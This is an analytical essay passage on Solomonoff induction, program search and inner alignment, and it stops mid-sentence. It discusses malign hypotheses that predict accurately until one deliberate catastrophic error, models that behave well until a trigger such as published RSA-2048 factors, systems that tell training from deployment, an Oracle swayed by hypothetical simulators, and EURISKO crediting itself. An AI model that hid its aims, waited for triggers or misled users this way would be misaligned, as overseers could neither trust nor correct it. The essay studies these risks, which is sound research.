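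If a solution takes 40 bits from scratch but only 12 bits as an extension of an earlier program, Levin's bound on search time falls by a factor of 2^28, about 270 million. Splitting the time equally between extending the earlier program and searching from scratch doubles the bound, so an unhelpful earlier program can waste at most half the time. Schmidhuber estimates that, in total, the method takes about eight times as long as the theoretical optimum for a given set of starting probabilities.

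Programs in OOPS can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow them, which alters the search. In Schmidhuber's experiment, OOPS first learned to print k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30. This took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then searched for a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days it had a program that solved every case up to 30 disks, the largest of which requires more than a billion moves. By reusing its earlier solution, OOPS had found opening code that changed the probabilities of later instructions and made the search about 1,000 times faster.

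The search produced that code, which then directed part of the search. The code doesn't clearly meet the definition of a mesa-optimiser, because changing probabilities doesn't require comparing alternatives, and the outer search still did the testing. But the programming language is universal, so a later program could contain a complete search procedure.

### Random edits

Another approach, genetic programming, randomly mutates and recombines a population of programs and keeps the better ones. Schmidhuber objects that most versions don't allow loops or recursion and never learn better ways of making programs.

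Random-walk sampling, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, follows one program at a time. It makes a small random edit and computes how much the edit changes the sum of the program's length and log loss. It accepts the edit if the sum falls, and accepts it with probability 2^(−Δ) if the sum rises by Δ bits. For example, it has a one in eight chance of accepting an edit that adds 3 bits of length and leaves the log loss unchanged, but it always accepts one that adds 3 bits of length and reduces log loss by 5 bits.

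If every edit is as likely as its reverse and a series of edits can lead from any program to any other, the sampler eventually spends time on each program in proportion to its posterior weight. It can therefore approximate the whole mixture, not only the best hypothesis. It is a doubtful case of an optimiser, because it scores programs but is designed to spend some of its time on worse ones. Simulated annealing turns the sampler into an optimiser by gradually making it less likely to accept worse programs.

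The sampler can take a very long time to move away from a program. If every possible edit makes the current program at least 40 bits worse, each attempt has at most about a one in a trillion chance of leaving it.

### Skipping programs that the data have ruled out

Each new observation contradicts infinitely many programs, and a learner could save much time by never considering them. *What program structures enable efficient induction?* (2024) proposes writing programs in a form that lets the learner skip them. The next shortest program that fits the data may look nothing like the current one, but modifying the current one usually takes much less computation than starting again.

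A program is easier to fix if it consists of loosely connected parts, because a wrong prediction then points to an error in only a few of them. Suppose a program has ten parts of 20 bits each and one part is wrong. Trying every replacement for each part in turn means testing about ten million candidates, compared with 2^200 for the whole program.

Another option in the proposal is a new code for the programs that the data haven't contradicted, with shorter strings for likelier programs. Since Levin search takes twice as long for each extra bit, a code that shortened the right program by ten bits would make the search about 1,000 times faster. But finding the code is another induction problem. One could look for a code that makes good codes easy to find, and so on, though each level takes time to learn. If a code omits a program by mistake, the effect is the same as giving that program a prior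 weight of zero.

### Learned proposers

Some systems learn which programs are worth trying. According to *Schema* (2026), DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2021) learns a library of reusable program components and a neural network that guides the search. If a routine takes 60 bits to write out, a program can refer to it in 6 bits once it is in a library of 64 components. This makes any program that uses the routine 54 bits shorter and far easier to find.

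Large language models can propose whole programs because they have been trained on a great deal of code. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model receives input-output examples and writes programs intended to fit them. A weighted set of these programs approximates the posterior. The prior is the probability that the model assigns to a program's source code before seeing any data, so two programs that compute the same function can have quite different priors.

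*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write programs that imitate other agents, and cites Solomonoff's theory as a reason to prefer short ones. *Schema* describes an agent that records what happens in its environment, tests each version of its program against that record, and revises the program when a prediction fails. This resembles the incremental modification in the 2024 proposal.

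These systems construct programs in the full sense, because different data lead them to write different code. A proposer and a test together form an optimiser over programs. The proposer is also the product of an earlier optimisation, usually gradient descent, so it could itself be a mesa-optimiser.

Bounded inductors also lose the guarantee that every hypothesis gets considered. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose six verbal hypotheses for each small grid puzzle. They multiplied each hypothesis's accuracy by a simplicity score and combined the predictions. They acknowledge that the method isn't universal, and that no scoring scheme can recover a correct hypothesis that the model fails to propose.

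Barber and colleagues report that their scores spread probability more evenly than Bayesian averaging with equal priors. This evenness probably reflects their formula more than Solomonoff's theory. Their simplicity score falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to 0 for the longest, so the longest gets no weight however accurate it is. Solomonoff's prior would divide a hypothesis's weight by about a million for every 20 extra bits, which would usually concentrate the weight more.

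Suppose a hypothesis should have half the posterior weight, but the proposer generates it only once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred samples would then include it about 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the sampled hypotheses would share all the weight, and the inductor could not tell from their scores that one was missing.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a language model needs an explicit search over programs to come closer to Solomonoff induction. The model would then base its forecasts on programs that could have generated the text. The search would add no information, but it would let the model use hypotheses it otherwise could not. With limits on program length and computing time, the result would still be approximate.

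### Cohen and Hubinger on generating hypotheses

In the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and Hubinger disagreed about whether a machine that generates its hypotheses efficiently keeps the safety of one that considers them all. Cohen had suggested that greater intelligence might make the problem of inner optimisers go away, since error bounds offer protection in the Bayesian case and neural networks have no such bounds. Hubinger replied that the protection came from inefficiency. He argued that even with enormous computing power, people would use something like gradient descent, because it achieves more than a Bayesian method for the same amount of computation.

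Cohen answered that generating hypotheses is a crucial part of intelligent prediction, and that exact Bayesian reasoning does it by brute force. A learner that generated only the relevant hypotheses would save time by ignoring obviously wrong models. Its posterior would be roughly the same as that of exact Bayesian reasoning, so it should be about equally safe. If its generator missed plausible hypotheses, the learner might become unsafe, but it would also become noticeably less intelligent.

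The first part of this is right, since leaving out hypotheses can't change a forecast by more than their total posterior weight. But Cohen's learner is safe because it asks for help when plausible models disagree. If the generator misses the one accurate model, the others may all give the same wrong answer, and then the learner won't ask. Another participant observed that the generator needn't find every plausible model as long as it doesn't miss the true one. This participant hoped it would be enough to find a hypothesis that itself finds the true one, but didn't know how to prove it.

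Hubinger called Cohen's argument a good point, and said perhaps he didn't expect training processes to be that competent. He thought local search, which repeatedly makes small improvements to one model, would be more efficient than global search for any realistic amount of computation. The space might contain every model a human could think of, but a local search finds only the most easily reached model that performs well. Safety then depends on that one model, much as it would if a Bayesian used only the best hypothesis.

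A participant suggested running the search many times, using random starting points or simulated annealing, to obtain something like the top N models. Hubinger agreed that this would be progress. However, he pointed to evidence that models from the same training process behave very similarly, and increasingly so as networks get larger, so a hundred such models might all make the same mistake.

Cohen doubted that a system with only one easily found model could do science at a human level, since scientists compare many hypotheses and design experiments to decide between them. Even understanding an ambiguous remark requires at least two models of what the speaker meant. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent isn't powerful enough to do science, but thought it could find an agent that is, just as evolution produced intelligent predictors without being one itself.

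Cohen then suggested that a trained network might consider many different world models each time it runs. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two positions, and it describes program-generating language models fairly well. They can generate many different hypotheses for one problem, as Cohen expected, but those hypotheses all come from a single network produced by gradient descent, as Hubinger expected. Their variety is therefore not independent evidence that the network is safe. If the network systematically leaves out some kind of hypothesis, taking more samples may not help.

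### How candidates can exploit a search

An imperfect search can also favour candidates that interfere with it. In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), John Wentworth illustrates this possibility with a ball rolling down a hilly, very high-dimensional surface, as in gradient descent. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, so a small ridge can keep it from a steep drop nearby. When two ridges push it in different directions, it follows the one that steers it more strongly. Over time, it tends to end up among ridges that are good at keeping it on their own path, and its descent becomes very slow.

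Wentworth gives two real examples. Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy, but energy barriers slow them down. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, and this feedback eventually led to life. Similarly, evolution selects for organisms that reproduce well, but some genes spread by biasing which variant gets passed on. In an extreme case, a gene that favours male offspring can spread until the species dies out. A commenter questioned whether this could happen, since a shortage of females should favour genes with the opposite effect, but then found that it can if the gene is on the Y chromosome.

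The same thing could happen in a search over programs. Suppose a learner makes one edit at a time and keeps the edit only if predictions improve. If one of its programs contains a checksum of its own code and stops working when the checksum is wrong, almost any single edit will break it. The learner therefore keeps the original, even if a much better program is only two edits away. Among programs that predict equally well, those that resist editing last longest, even though the learner wasn't designed to favour them.

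Exact updating doesn't have this weakness, because the ratio between two hypotheses' weights depends only on their prior weights and their own predictions. No hypothesis can prevent another from being considered, and the order in which they are examined makes no difference. If the checksum takes 50 bits, it only reduces the program's weight by a factor of 2^50. Levin search also avoids this kind of interference, because a program's share of the time depends only on its length. In OOPS, an earlier program can influence what the search tries next, but only during half of the search time.

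Even exact updating can give weight to a program that predicts well for a while and then errs on purpose. A commenter under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* attributes that problem to a faulty specification. The commenter holds that if the objective, prior and data were correct, the only inner alignment problem left would be manipulation of an imperfect search.

It is less clear how often such manipulation happens. Wentworth was asked how his "demons" differ from ordinary local minima, where a search gets stuck by accident. He replied that the obstacles must compete, so the search systematically ends up with the ones that steer it best. He doubted that a surface of pure noise would produce demons, and said he didn't know what properties a surface needs to produce them.

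One commenter discussed EURISKO, a program that wrote programs, which Douglas Lenat developed to discover useful rules of thumb. It produced a rule that inserted its own name as the creator of other valuable rules and so was credited with them. The commenter suspected that this was only a local optimum, where EURISKO would probably have stayed stuck without producing anything more capable.

*Tessellating Hills* (2020) looked for demons in gradient descent on a fairly simple mathematical function. It is weak evidence about real training, as its creator agreed, because the function itself tended to make movement in a given direction strengthen whatever was pushing that way.

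Another commenter argued that a search on stored data can't stay trapped forever, because it can return to a saved state or restart, whereas an agent in the physical world can permanently lose resources to whatever exploits it. Wentworth expected the problem to arise in some form for any imperfect optimiser, including simulated annealing. Restarting also helps less if repeated runs of the same process tend to produce similar models, as Hubinger argued.

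## When an inner search has goals of its own

A program that finds shortest tours has a narrow objective. It has no description of anyone who might read the answer, so its objective can't rank one action by the reader above another.

Such a program could have aims beyond its task only if its objective concerned the world that receives its output and it had a model of how the output affects that world. Inside a mixture, it would also have to predict correctly until a false prediction was worth making, because errors reduce a hypothesis's weight. A program that does this is called a malign hypothesis.

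If a programmer made an honest predictor malign by adding instructions, the malign version would be longer and so start with far less weight. It couldn't catch up while the two made the same predictions. Deliberately written malice is therefore a minor problem when the mixture also contains the honest version. The best-known argument for worrying about malign hypotheses concerns programs whose text contains no aims.

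### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign. "Universal prior" is the usual name in this debate for Solomonoff's weighting of programs. He imagined that people connect a camera to a predictor that uses this prior, and then base economically important decisions on its forecasts. An honest hypothesis about the camera's data would simulate our universe from its physical laws, pick out the camera, and describe how it turns light into bits. The laws may be short, but the camera is a tiny and arbitrary part of the universe, so pointing to it takes many bits. Christiano thinks that a very different kind of program might need fewer. His argument has four premises:

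1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life develops.
2. Some of that life wants to influence people in other universes who base decisions on the universal prior.
3. It can work out who these people are and what data they will give their predictors, and it can copy those data into the part of its own universe that the program prints.
4. The program needs no more bits than the honest hypothesis.

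If all four are true, the simulated civilisation has a considerable share of the mixture's weight when an important decision comes up. It can then make a false forecast, for example that a certain plan will turn out well, and accept the resulting loss of weight.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a predictor that turns malign need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the program doesn't have to contain the strategy if the inhabitants of the universe it simulates work it out for themselves.

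### Life in simple universes

Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can simulate universes hospitable to life. Like the 16-byte estimate for the Game of Life, this is speculative. But the argument requires only one suitable universe, so it could hold even if nearly all simple universes cannot support life.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the simulating universe Adversaria and the user's universe Predictoria. He points out that intelligence has to develop from Adversaria's physics. If the program had to describe intelligent beings explicitly, another program could use that description to point to the predictor in Predictoria and leave out Adversaria.

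Wyeth also credits Demski with observing that intelligent life probably has to develop early. Writing down a typical step number around 10^60 takes about 200 bits, so a program that has to point to a late moment may lose its advantage in length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. This favours Adversaria if its civilisation lasts long enough, because its inhabitants can wait for a step with such a number before sending anything, while a camera starts recording whenever somebody switches it on.

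### Why anyone would try

A civilisation has a motive to make the attempt only if it cares what happens in universes it can never visit. Wyeth suspects that such concern is a philosophical mistake. The argument weakens only slightly if few civilisations have this motive. If one in 1,000 makes the attempt, the malign hypothesis loses about ten bits of weight.

Studying other universes would also take computing power that the inhabitants could use for things they value in their own universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers that the amount of computing power needed is fairly fixed and that there are many universes to influence, so the effort might still be worthwhile.

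If many civilisations tried, their efforts might cancel out, and civilisations that foresaw this wouldn't bother. But according to the essay, weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. A hundred equally simple civilisations could also each decide at random whether to interfere, with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, so that usually at most one does.

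The blogger nostalgebraist, who doubts the whole argument, raises a harder problem. Adversaria's inhabitants presumably also want to know what kind of universe they are in. By deceiving others who ask the same question, they help to create a multiverse in which beings like themselves get deceived. The scheme makes sense only if they have some reason to expect to be among the deceivers rather than the deceived. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly argues that if everyone recognised the danger, nobody would use the prior for decisions, so nobody would gain by corrupting it. The incentive would return if some civilisations failed to notice.

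### Finding the output

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for what to print. In one of the essay's examples, the program simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, it prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise, so anyone who could move the iron would control the output.

The inhabitants can't observe what their program prints, because the machine's output tape is write-only and has no effect on the simulated universe. One critic made this the main objection to Christiano's argument. If the machine has an input tape, two work tapes, two symbols and ten internal states, its table of instructions has 80 entries, each of which can print a 0, a 1 or nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything about their physics, they would have no evidence for choosing among the 3^80 (about 1.5 × 10^38) possible output rules. Guessing the correct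 one carries a penalty of about 127 bits.

Christiano replied that honest hypotheses face the same difficulty. Few of the possible output rules for our universe produce the data from one particular camera. Specifying one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe by brute force takes about 330 bits, not counting the description of how the camera works. The inhabitants also have an advantage over the camera, because they can choose places that are easy to describe and send signals through many of them at once. In the Game of Life, for example, they might control the cells near those that were alive at the start.

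The critic doubted that easily described places would help. If the output came from a simple region, a much simpler program could print the same thing, so inhabitants whose universe has a large weight should expect its output to depend on complicated features. But this is true only of regions nobody has altered, because someone can write a complicated message in a simple place. The inhabitants would still need an output rule that hadn't already printed many wrong bits, and Christiano suggests rules that begin printing very late or under conditions that never occur naturally.

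The critic also argued that inhabitants who think their universe runs only while its output is right would want to keep it right, because the final false forecast would be suicidal. This concern is reasonable for a real machine that stops running refuted programs. In the ideal mixture, however, a program's weight can fall to zero without affecting anything inside it.

### Modelling a more powerful predictor

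The inhabitants must also know what data the user will see. The universal prior is incomputable, as nostalgebraist points out, so no computable universe can contain anyone who uses it. The inhabitants could influence this ideal prior, but they could not simulate its users. They can only study people who use some computable approximation. A practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life develops is extremely slow, so the inhabitants would probably be unable to influence it.

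Even if the approximation did include Adversaria, slowness would be a problem. To see what the user will read, the inhabitants simulate the user's universe. The predictor in that universe runs the program for Adversaria, which contains the same simulation again. Each level also includes many irrelevant galaxies, so the inner copy of Adversaria runs more slowly than the outer one. By the time the inhabitants see the inner copy print a particular bit, their own program has already printed it, so they can no longer change it.

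A commenter answered that the inhabitants could reason about the user without a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government, for example, doesn't need to build a copy of the government to guess which signs of reliability the officials will look for. Some chess programs evaluate a position by simulating random moves for both players from some point on, and this crude model of the opponent works quite well.

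In response, nostalgebraist questioned whether small errors in such a model would stay small. Any viscosity at all, even the small amount in air, produces a thin layer of slow air along an aeroplane's wing that greatly affects how the wing behaves. A model that ignores viscosity leaves out this layer and gets the wing's behaviour badly wrong. Similarly, if each simulated predictor contains a cruder approximation of the prior than the one outside it, the outermost forecasts might be very different from those in the ideal case.

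Reflective oracles, which let agents in the same world predict each other consistently, could remove the mismatch between levels. One participant thought a civilisation that reacted to the oracle's answers might be able to send only random noise, just as the only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is random play. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has conveyed 99 bits. They agreed that the question needs a proper mathematical model, which neither had.

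This premise has the least support of the four. A hypothesis may well model some predictors better than they model it, but no one has shown that this is possible when the predictor considers every program. At the other extreme, a strict limit on running time would exclude simulated civilisations.

### Comparing the lengths

Suppose that the honest hypothesis takes h bits, and that specifying Adversaria, its output rule and its decision to try takes a bits. The inhabitants don't know which user their program's output will reach, so they have to spread their predictions over many possible users. However, they can ignore all data streams except those that someone uses with the universal prior to make an important decision. If this saves them s bits, the malign hypothesis has a length plus log loss of about

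a + h − s.

It therefore outweighs the honest hypothesis if s is greater than a. This assumes that the inhabitants have unlimited computing power and otherwise assign the same probabilities as the user's prior.

Christiano thinks civilisations of this kind could plausibly have more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant prior weight, which makes a at most about 20 or 30 bits. If one data stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, s is about 50 bits. Even if a is 30 bits, the malign hypothesis would then have about a million times the weight of the honest one.

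The estimates in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* can give the opposite result. The paper estimates 16 bytes for a Game of Life civilisation, so *a* is 128 bits. It also supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that makes the inhabitants' program especially short, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these assumptions offset at most about 40 bits, which leaves the malign hypothesis at least about 88 bits behind.

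The essay concludes that simulated civilisations probably control a considerable part of the prior. Its guess is that the data identifying an important use of the prior contain at least a million bytes, which makes the number of bits needed to specify a simple universe look trivial. But the number of bits saved can be smaller than the amount of data, because an honest program can also compute much of the data from the laws of physics, and whatever both hypotheses have to specify cancels out. The comparison depends on how rare important uses are under the prior, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

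The essay suggests that users could reduce the saving by choosing their universal machine based on an unpredictable historical detail. If the inhabitants couldn't tell which version of the prior they were facing, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by targeting favourable versions.

A program might also get the same saving without a civilisation if it directly assumed that its data belong to an important user of the prior. The critic who raised the problem of the output tape proposed this as a competitor that would never turn against its user. Christiano expects such a program to be longer, because describing the universal prior in its own language takes more bits than describing the simplest universes. The critic thought a civilisation would involve a similar overhead.

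Wyeth quotes another way of comparing the lengths, from Wei Dai. Suppose that both universes have the same physical laws P but different starting conditions, and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. The shortest programs for the real and the simulated data have lengths of about

K(P) + K(Predictoria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the planet)

K(P) + K(Adversaria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

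Neither is obviously longer, and Wei Dai concludes that the trillion simulations together far outweigh the original. This step is doubtful because the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most 1, and pointing to one of a trillion similar simulations takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. The simulations outweigh the original only if they occupy much more of the easily described space in their universe than the planet does in its own.

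Adversaria's influence may also weaken over time. If the simulators interfere only after pivotal moments, and such moments have short descriptions, these moments must become rarer, because there are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits. Wyeth concludes that Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation, though this could take a very long time. Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each simulation some time after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria's history. The simulations would then keep their combined weight.

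### An inductor that does not expect a body

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument because he thought Solomonoff induction was a correct way to reason, so if it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation, we should too, and there would be no attack. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't favour hypotheses in which a predictor receives the data. We know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, so it treats data from inside a star or a cloud of dust as no less natural than data from a robot's camera.

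An honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a robot. Adversaria already implies most of this information, because it would only simulate decision-makers. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics. He thinks it can't save many more, because a universe full of intelligent life makes intelligence easy to describe once its physics is given.

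Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God that starts from the surprise of being a thinking creature instead of a rock and explains it by a thinking creator who takes an interest in thinking creatures. People usually find the surprise misplaced, since only thinking creatures can wonder about it, but Solomonoff induction has no way to discount it. He still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. He notes that Predictoria would have to be computable and preferably simple, and that its predictor would have to be able to reason about Adversaria.

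A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* takes the same diagnosis further. The reviewer imagines a being that wakes up without memories, surrounded by wizards who say they have summoned it to save their world. It learns that world's laws but keeps asking why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. The laws don't explain this, but simulators who care about the summoned being's decisions would, so it concludes that they exist and starts to serve them. The reviewer thinks any sufficiently powerful reasoner could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and that a speed prior would not be enough to prevent it.

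A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in such an argument, and suggested that an AI could stop whenever its motives conflicted. The reviewer replied that an AI would never act if it stopped at every slight conflict, and that if it ignored slight conflicts, the malign hypotheses would win anyway because the AI would consider them astronomically more likely.

### The same argument without Solomonoff induction

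Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without a universal prior. In his story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether its president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with an alien civilisation or of surrendering to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that simulations containing only itself and its observations take little compute, so it is more likely to be in one of them than in the real world. The simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and they can show the Oracle an approving president whenever it recommends surrender. The Oracle therefore predicts that surrender will win approval.

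Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how the humans used the Oracle. The first is that they didn't share its view of its situation. A farmer whose family the aliens enslave can object that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The second, more serious mistake is that they asked for the probability of an observation instead of the expected value of the decision. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. Weighted by importance, the real world then counts about 1,000 times as much as the simulation, so the humans should fight.

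According to Matolcsi, Christiano's argument differs from the general version only in how it measures probability. The general version relies on many simulations in large universes, while the Solomonoff version needs only one, as long as it is in an easily described place in a simple universe.

The two arguments share a structure but have different weaknesses. Matolcsi's simulators need to understand only a bounded reasoner, so nostalgebraist's objection about incomputable predictors doesn't apply. But his Oracle has to accept a particular way of counting itself among simulated and real observers. A Solomonoff mixture doesn't reason about its situation, and simulated civilisations affect it only if their programs have enough weight. The proposed remedy is also harder to apply to a mixture, because its forecast doesn't show how much of it comes from hypotheses in which the decision hardly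 matters. Matolcsi thinks none of this will probably matter in practice in the near or medium term.

One commenter on Wyeth's post also suspected that the problem lay in how agents decide, because an agent that refused to do what simulators wanted would give them no reason to simulate it. Another participant replied that a malign hypothesis would make the agent's model of the world begin to predict that most actions lead to disaster, without looking like an attack. The participant added that every method of making decisions has to start from a model of the world.

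### Inner failure or bad specification

Inner alignment, in its original sense, concerns whether a mesa-optimiser shares the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that expresses what people want. In the comments on Demski's 2021 prospectus for formal research on inner alignment, Wentworth argued that malign hypotheses are a specification problem and therefore belong to outer alignment.

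Wentworth's main example is an agent called Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate anyone who predicts him. If a model predicts him correctly, he can influence its user by choosing what to do. A prediction that doesn't depend on what he will really do is useless. Wentworth concludes that the fault lies in the question, because nobody has said what a good answer would be. In another example, an agent in the user's world bargains with a simulated agent in a Solomonoff-like mixture. The outside agent produces a very specific string of bits that the simulated agent predicts perfectly, which raises the simulated agent's weight. In return, the simulated agent manipulates the user on the outside agent's behalf.

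Wentworth treats the objective, the data and the prior as a single specification. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a classifier's training data has the same effect as swapping them in its objective, so it makes little sense to call only one of these a bad objective. If the whole specification were right, the best-scoring result would be good by definition, and the only remaining inner failure would be manipulation of an imperfect search.

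Demski accepted that choosing a good prior is part of specifying what we want, but saw no reason why a problem couldn't be both an inner and an outer alignment problem. He also thought that malign hypotheses differ from other faults in a prior. Statisticians usually judge priors by average error or by how quickly mistakes become rare, and a malign hypothesis can do well on both measures while still making one deliberate error at a moment when it is catastrophic. Understanding such errors requires thinking about agents inside the prior. On this view, if a search selects an agent with its own aims, that is an inner alignment problem however thorough the search was. Another participant preferred to treat attacks by imagined adversaries as a separate security problem, like hacking.

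The classification affects what people would try to fix. A more thorough search should help if malign hypotheses result from imperfect search, but if they result from the prior, it will only find them more reliably, and the remedy is to change the prior or the question. An exact Solomonoff mixture has no imperfect search to manipulate, so on Wentworth's classification it can't have an inner alignment failure, though it can still give most of its weight to a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense. Demski's view that the problem can be both inner and outer fits this case better, because it separates the cause of the failure from the kind of program that carries it out.

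The implications of either position for neural networks are less clear. One participant thought a network's built-in preferences could be malign even if the universal prior were not, and doubted that the two were closely related. Demski said that if the universal prior turned out to be safe, he would argue for approximating it directly instead of using neural networks.

### What the argument implies about writing programs

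Christiano's argument requires only inhabitants who can control their universe's output and have a reason to mislead whoever reads it. The argument would be just as strong if they did every calculation by hand, but a civilisation that studied users in other universes would almost certainly write programs to do so. If that civilisation's hypothesis dominated the mixture, the forecasts would then depend on software written by simulated people to meet a criterion.

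A hypothesis can also write programs without being malicious. For example, one that prints the shortest program for each task in a list has no goals concerning whoever reads those programs.

A malign hypothesis could also cause people outside the mixture to write programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a user who asks the predictor what program to write and run next. The inhabitants simulated by the hypothesis would want a program that served their values, and might try to get the user to write one that recreated them. That program would run in the user's world and add no hypothesis to the mixture.

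## What prediction guarantees rule out

A malign hypothesis has influence only while it predicts well, and the error bounds for Solomonoff induction limit the mixture's total error. These bounds rule out a predictor that keeps making serious mistakes, but they still allow a single serious mistake at the worst possible moment. Accurate prediction overall therefore does not guarantee that inner optimisers are harmless.

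### One wrong forecast in a million

Suppose the shortest honest program for some data takes 1,000 bits and a malign program takes 980. Both predict the first million symbols correctly. A user then bases an important decision on the forecast of the next symbol, which is 1, but the malign program predicts 0 with certainty. The malign program has 2^20 times the weight of the honest one, so if all other programs have negligible weight, the mixture assigns the correct symbol a probability of about one in a million. The user acts on the false forecast, the malign program loses all its weight, and the mixture makes no more mistakes.

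This is compatible with every bound. A 1,000-bit program for the sequence allows up to 1,000 wrong guesses, and the mixture has made one. It also allows 1,000 bits of log loss, and the mixture has lost 20 on the fatal symbol. Averaged over the whole sequence, that loss is 0.00002 bits per symbol, which hardly any test of accuracy would pick up. The bounds add up errors without weighting them by the harm they do to the user, so a mistake that costs a billion pounds counts the same as one that costs a pound.

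The malign program could also hedge by giving the truth a probability of 0.1 per cent. It would then lose only about ten bits and still have about 1,000 times the honest program's weight, enough to mislead the user again. Two such errors would roughly use up its lead. The mixture loses about ten bits with each error of this size, so it can make no more than about 100 of them, however long the sequence. That limit is useful if the user can tolerate a mistake, but not if a single mistake is fatal. A long run of correct forecasts doesn't show that the errors are over, because a malign program can predict correctly for a long time before it misleads the user.

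The bounds depend only on the probabilities a hypothesis assigns, so they also don't restrict how it computes them. The brute-force program for 20-point tours satisfies the bounds just as well as a stored table of the same tours would.

### Effects that no score records

A hypothesis loses no weight for false predictions that the agent never tests. An agent like AIXI predicts the consequences of every available action but takes only one. If a malign hypothesis predicts the consequences of action A correctly and falsely predicts disaster from every other action, the agent takes A and never observes what the others would have done.

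Programs on a real machine can also have physical side effects. Demski's *formal inner alignment prospectus* gives the example of a row-hammer attack, in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change. The prospectus borrows the term "Cartesian daemons" for inner optimisers that act only through the system's intended inputs and outputs, and "non-Cartesian" for the rest. A bound on prediction errors covers only Cartesian daemons.

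Testing might catch some of the failures that the bounds allow. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant suggested training a predictor in many synthetic environments where false predictions do no harm. If it runs in n of them, each for as long as it will later run in the real world, the chance of an undetected failure falls to about 1/n. Hubinger replied that this works against a model that errs at random but not against one that waits for a particular signal. Such a model could behave well until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge, because no training environment could contain those factors. The participant answered that if the real environment is drawn from the same prior as the synthetic ones, a model can't use any signal to distinguish them. Hubinger thought it would probably be impossible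 to prevent any competitive system from distinguishing training from deployment, and he is surely right about systems that read current text.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines a Bayesian imitator and proves guarantees for it. The imitator avoids some of these problems by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree.

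At each step, the imitator either chooses an action or asks a human demonstrator to choose one, and the environment returns an observation. The imitator should act as the demonstrator would. Earlier theorems about imitation covered environments that restart, such as a driving simulator that supplies a new car after every crash, but here the environment never restarts. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly, and their behaviour may depend on the entire history. The hypotheses are a countable set of models of the demonstrator, for example all programs that run in linear time, weighted by length.

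The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

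The following example uses α = 0.15, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice.

| | Posterior weight | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Model C (not retained) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary mixture | – | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.16 | – |
| Imitator | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If model A is the true one, the demonstrator never accelerates here, including when the imitator queries it. The ordinary mixture would still accelerate 16 per cent of the time. The imitator never does, because A gives accelerating zero probability, and that is enough to rule it out.

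The veto lasts as long as the imitator retains the true model. If w is that model's prior weight,

P(the true model is retained at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If α is a thousandth of w, the true model's initial weight, the probability that the true model is always retained is at least 99.9 per cent. The data are the demonstrator's own choices, so although the true model's posterior weight may rise or fall with each action, the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the weight is above α, which is enough for the model to be retained. This bound holds however well a malign model predicts.

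A guarantee of this kind would be worthless if the imitator asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues therefore also bound the probability θ_t of asking at step t:

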